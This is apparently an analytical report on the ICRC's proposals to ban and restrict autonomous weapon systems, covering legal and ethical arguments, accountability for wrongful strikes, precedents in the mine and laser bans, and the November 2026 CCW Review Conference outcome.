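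### Is artillery any different?

Gunners often cannot see the people they fire at, and the situation at a target can change while a long-range missile is in flight. For example, a civilian truck may pull up beside the target. In this respect, users of ordinary weapons also do not know what will happen.

The ICRC answers that gunners have chosen the specific target, time and place, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive. They therefore have less to find out. A gunner can study the target, the area around it and how far shells usually stray, while the user of the truck-hunting weapon would have to study every road it might search.

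The difference is real but partly one of degree. A battery that shells a large area for hours without observing it may know less about its victims than a ship's crew knows about what an automatic gun will hit over open water. The law already forbids firing blindly into a town, whether a person or a machine aims the gun. The comparison with artillery therefore does little to excuse autonomous weapons, but it supports judging them by how and where people use them as well as by how they work.

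### Would machines do better than people?

The ICRC compares people attacking targets they have chosen with people using autonomous weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. In its view, the second method worsens every existing difficulty in foreseeing and limiting effects. Supporters of autonomous weapons instead compare machines with human soldiers, and argue that machines could comply with the law better. The ICRC considers this the wrong comparison because humans use weapons either way.

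This is a fairer comparison, but it does not show which method would harm fewer civilians. If human operators wrongly approved 1% of civilian trucks, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 200 would also be 87%. The ICRC can say that an operator who looks at a particular truck may notice something that no profile contains, and can later explain the choice. Those are real advantages if the operator has time to look, but they matter little when approvals take seconds.

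Supporters also claim that autonomous weapons are more precise. The ICRC says they reduce precision, because their users know less about the eventual target and about when and where force will land. The two sides partly mean different things by precision. A munition may hit within a metre of the truck it selected but have selected the wrong truck. Armed forces can also use better sensors and guidance against targets that a person has chosen, so limits on autonomy need not deprive them of those improvements.

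The ICRC's case is weaker where a person cannot guide the weapon. If the enemy has jammed communications, the practical alternative to a munition that seeks out tanks may be an artillery barrage, which could kill more civilians. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may oblige users to prefer a weapon that allows human intervention, but the same duty could sometimes favour the autonomous one.

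### Who answers for a wrongful strike?

Investigators will find it hard to attribute a strike that nobody can explain. According to the ICRC's 2021 paper, users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a weapon also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person. Speed also weakens accountability, because an operator with only seconds to act may have no real chance to prevent the harm. The 2019 paper adds that operators may come to treat the machine as an authority and shift moral responsibility onto it.

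The ICRC does not develop this argument in its 2026 paper, which leaves accountability outside its scope and refers readers to *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study by Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022). They later wrote on an ICRC blog (2023) that the policy debate had treated the question only superficially.

The best-known philosophical argument is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have been careful and have warned that the system could choose wrongly. The commander did not control its choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. He compares them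 to child soldiers, who are not fully under their commanders' control but are too young to bear the blame.

His argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who orders the fire takes the risk that shells will go astray. A weapon doesn't need such independence to meet the ICRC's definition, and a landmine has none. For the weapons the definition covers, the natural reply is the one Spoerri of the ICRC gave in 2011, that a human must at some point switch the weapon on.

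Others extend that reply to more advanced systems. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke would assign responsibility through the military chain of command. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high rank could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance. This would ensure that someone is held responsible, and holding that person responsible would be less unfair because they had volunteered.

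The reply works reasonably well for moral blame. A commander who activates a weapon without knowing what will trigger it has full control over that choice and can be blamed for it. Criminal guilt is more difficult, because a court must establish what the accused knew and intended, and agreeing to take responsibility doesn't give someone that knowledge or intent.

Intent is easy to establish if someone programs a weapon to attack civilians, but much harder if a commander merely took a risk. As Bo and colleagues explain, Additional Protocol I requires that a person act "wilfully", which the ICRC and international tribunals take to include recklessness but not negligence. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires intent, and many scholars think recklessness is not enough.

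If the commander in the truck example launched the weapon knowing its error rate and the traffic, that looks reckless. A court applying Additional Protocol I might convict, but a conviction under the Rome Statute would be doubtful. A commander who never asked about the error rate might only be negligent and escape conviction under both. Failing to take precautions violates IHL but is not in itself a war crime. The law is also unsettled on whether someone who fails to stop an unlawful attack commits a war crime.

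Digital logs from autonomous weapons could improve the evidence by showing who set the target profile, who activated the weapon and what its sensors recorded. But they may not show why opaque software treated a civilian truck as a match, which makes it harder to connect a person's decision with the resulting deaths.

A state is responsible for what its agents do and fail to do, including a failure to review a weapon properly, so responsibility does not have to rest on one person. This is useful when many people contributed to a mistake. But states have not agreed which unforeseen effects amount to a violation. Bo and colleagues recommend that states clarify what the people who develop and use these weapons must know and how much care they must take. If those standards required a commander to obtain the error rate and estimate the traffic before activation, the commander could no longer use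 not having asked as a defence.

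## The proposed prohibitions and limits, and what states did with them

If states adopted the ICRC's proposals, the law would settle some of these questions before a commander had to. In its May 2021 position, the ICRC asks states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and to restrict the design and use of all the others, which diplomats call a two-tier approach. The ICRC said in June 2026 that the aim is to stop the most unacceptable of these weapons and leave the rest lawful within limits.

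### What the package contains

The ICRC proposes banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it considers indiscriminate because their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also proposes banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons". Because of the words "or used", this second ban would also apply to a unit that reprogrammed a tank-hunting munition to look for people.

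For the remaining weapons the ICRC proposed four kinds of limit, modelled on what armed forces mostly did already:

| Kind of limit | What the ICRC suggested | Military practice in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Only military objectives by nature | Used mainly against missiles, aircraft, warships, radars and tanks |
| Duration, area and scale | Tight enough for a person to judge a specific attack | Autonomous mode on for short periods; many weapons fixed in place |
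| Situations of use | Only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Used far from civilians, or behind barriers, warning signs and exclusion zones |
| Human–machine interaction | Effective supervision, timely intervention and deactivation | An operator watching almost every weapon in real time, able to override it or switch it off |

In a 2020 study, the ICRC and SIPRI sorted such measures into three types of control. According to Grounded Curiosity, these are controls on the weapon's parameters of use (including its targets), on the environment, and on the interaction between people and machines. The 2021 package divides the parameters of use into limits on targets and limits on duration, area and scale.

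The ICRC wants a combination of limits because each makes the others easier to keep. A crew can supervise a ship's gun closely because the gun stays on the ship, fires only at missiles and runs in autonomous mode for a short time. Nobody can supervise a munition that searches for tanks out of radio contact, so its user would have to limit it to a smaller area and a shorter mission to be equally sure of the result.

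Existing practice shows that armies can accept such limits on the weapons they had in 2021. It is weaker evidence about future weapons, because crews kept tight control of the existing ones partly to avoid hitting their own side, and missiles over the sea are unusually easy targets. The same limits would put an army at a much greater disadvantage on longer missions and in cities.

### Why the ICRC would ban weapons that target people

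The legal argument starts from the fact that a person's protection from attack depends on conduct, intention and circumstances. If a commander sends a munition to find armed men on a hillside, by the time it arrives one of them may be lying wounded, another may have thrown away his rifle, and a farmer with a shotgun may have come to look for his goats. Striking any of the three would be unlawful, but all of them could match the munition's target profile.

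The ICRC argues that people surrender, react to wounds and take part in fighting in too many ways for a designer to capture in a target profile. Their status can also change between launch and strike, unlike a warship's, so a commander who judged everyone in the area correctly at launch may be wrong minutes later. The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

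The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also raises the concern that police forces could acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could acquire them too.

The ethical argument comes from the ICRC's report of April 2018 and has three connected parts:

- **Human agency.** People can deliberate about whether to kill, and weapons and software cannot. A person who deliberates may also show restraint and spare someone whom the law would allow them to kill.
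- **Moral responsibility.** If nobody deliberated about a death, nobody made a morally responsible decision to cause it.
- **Dignity.** A person who dies because sensor readings matched a pattern has died without anyone recognising them as a human being.

The ethical argument also applies to weapons that target tanks, because destroying a tank kills a crew whom nobody chose individually. The ICRC accepts that its concerns extend to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and says they are most acute when people are the target. That difference of degree would hardly justify banning weapons that target people while permitting those that target tanks. The legal argument supports the distinction better, since a tank's legal status is far more stable than a soldier's. But a tank crew can also try to surrender, and a munition that homes in on engine heat will not detect the attempt.

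### Mines and lasers as precedents

The ICRC's main precedent is the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997. It bans mines that explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person" and leaves anti-vehicle mines to other rules. States have therefore already distinguished between weapons triggered by people and weapons triggered by objects. In August 2026 the ICRC used the quoted phrase in its own draft ban.

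The comparison with mines has limits. States banned mines after decades of civilian injuries, many of them long after the fighting had ended. An autonomous weapon could switch itself off after an hour, and its sensors can detect more about a person than a pressure plate can. China, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban convention. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia, so states may abandon even an established ban when they feel less secure.

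The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is a closer precedent in timing, because it came before anyone had used the weapon in war. It covers only lasers designed to blind permanently, not range-finders or other military lasers, and an inspector can look for that design in the hardware. The difference between a lawful drone and a banned autonomous one may be a software setting, which makes violations much harder to detect.

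### Has anyone used such a weapon against people?

The ICRC argued that its proposed ban would match existing practice, since it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use except mines. Two months earlier, a UN panel of experts on Libya had published a report that seemed to contradict this. It described how drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons needed no data link to an operator once programmed, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

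The report does not refute the ICRC. The panel described what the weapons were programmed to do, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target in any particular attack or killed anyone. It also wrote that forces had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which could mean that operators were in control. STM said the drone does not attack without an operator's command. A weapon programmed to target trucks would also not be anti-personnel in the ICRC's sense, even if it killed the drivers.

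Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was still no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target people directly. In a joint statement that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, 2026).

The word "confirmed" matters because wreckage does not show whether a drone or its operator chose the victim, and armies rarely publish their logs. The ICRC's premise still fits what is known, but there may be unconfirmed cases.

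### The case against the ban

Opponents of new law can argue from IHL, as the ICRC does, that it already forbids any unlawful use of autonomous weapons against people, so a ban would only take away lawful uses. The ICRC's phrase "difficult to envisage" leaves room for such uses. One might be on a strip of ground between two trench lines that civilians left months ago, where the enemy jams every radio link and the defenders have too few soldiers to keep watch.

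Wounded and surrendering soldiers are still a problem in that strip, but opponents point out that Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. A gunner who shells a distant trench does not break this rule merely because a wounded man is lying there unseen. It is not obvious why the user of an autonomous weapon should face a stricter test.

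The best reply is that, unlike a shell, a weapon that seeks out human shapes one at a time will find a wounded man and strike him because of his shape, and he will be the only target of that attack. Its user could foresee this, since people are wounded in battle.

The United States goes further. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians when armies use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal restrictions, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Japan made a more practical point in 2024, when it asked for "effective" rules in preference to binding ones. It also wanted every state with advanced technology to take part; a treaty would not bind those that refused to join.

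A ban would therefore forbid some uses that present law allows, such as in an empty strip between trenches, which is a plausible case after years of static fronts in Ukraine. But it would give soldiers a rule they could apply without working out the odds each time. They would need such a rule most in towns, where the ICRC expects these weapons to spread and where a person's status is easiest to misjudge.

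### From a call for a treaty to a list of elements

Support for binding law grew after the ICRC's call in 2021. In February 2023, as the ICRC noted that year, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations on a treaty with prohibitions and regulations. In October, Guterres and Spoljaric asked world leaders to start negotiations and conclude them by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Soon afterwards, 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on these weapons at the UN General Assembly, and the ICRC saw the vote as a sign of momentum.

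In November 2023 the CCW parties gave the GGE until 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Guterres and Spoljaric had wanted a finished treaty by then.

The GGE's draft of July 2026 followed the two-tier approach. The ICRC called it a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations in its August working paper. Among other things, the draft:

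- prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as IHL requires;
- required human judgement and control, with specific measures to put this into practice;
- required realistic testing, and weapons that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

The ban on unpredictable effects was weaker than the one the ICRC proposed in 2021. It stayed close to the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks, and explainability had become a separate requirement. Still, the text included most of what the ICRC wanted on predictability and control.

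The draft left out two of the ICRC's proposals. It did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that had appeared in the chair's texts of May and December 2025. In 2021 the ICRC had offered that limit as an example of how states might restrict targets, but it now called the limit necessary. It proposed adding a sentence to the draft for each omission. The sentence on people would ban weapons that a person triggers by presence, proximity or contact, as well as any weapon with a target profile that represents people.

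The GGE added neither when it adopted its report on 4 September, and it also dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons. A later ICRC paper, cited by 日本時事新聞, criticizes the omission of this ban, which it says had broad support, and says the group did little more than confirm general principles of IHL.

The adopted elements keep many of the limits the ICRC had proposed. Under these elements, states should operate the weapons under responsible human command and control, and set suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and should guard against biased data and operators' excessive trust in machines. But these are measures for complying with existing law, and each government can decide what is suitable.

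### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China abstained. The resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so the vote overstates the support for a treaty. A better measure is the "nearly 100 countries" that spoke at the Review Conference in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

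The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several competing plans for the GGE, which 日本時事新聞 compares with the outcome:

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador, as committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
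| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. Both points are true, but governments could also weaken the document through such revisions, and the ICRC wants binding rules partly because they are stable.

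Russia's objections are known mainly from secondhand accounts, because most of the bargaining took place in private and the final document does not record who objected or why. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the parties never adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Løvold of the pro-treaty organisation Lex International, describes the final night. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

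On the final night, supporters of a treaty weakened their proposal in stages. They first proposed a "framework protocol", then an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was an offer to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

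The loss of those last words may matter more to the ICRC than the change of verb. A group that elaborates a text can still produce a protocol, and the GGE must recommend whether states should adopt the result as binding law. But the mandate no longer commits the group to prohibitions, which are the core of the 2021 package. The GGE must consider how existing law applies and whether states need to codify or develop it, so a document that only restates the law would fulfil the mandate.

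The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward". There was some progress, since the GGE previously had to collect elements and now has to write the instrument. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It renewed its call for the two bans and for restrictions on other autonomous weapons, and saw the large majority in favour of negotiations as a strong signal.

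The GGE will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and will report to the CCW parties in 2028. Its recommendation on legal status needs consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of the landmine ban went outside it in the 1990s, after the CCW parties had agreed only to restrict mines. They got a full ban within about a year, without the largest military powers.
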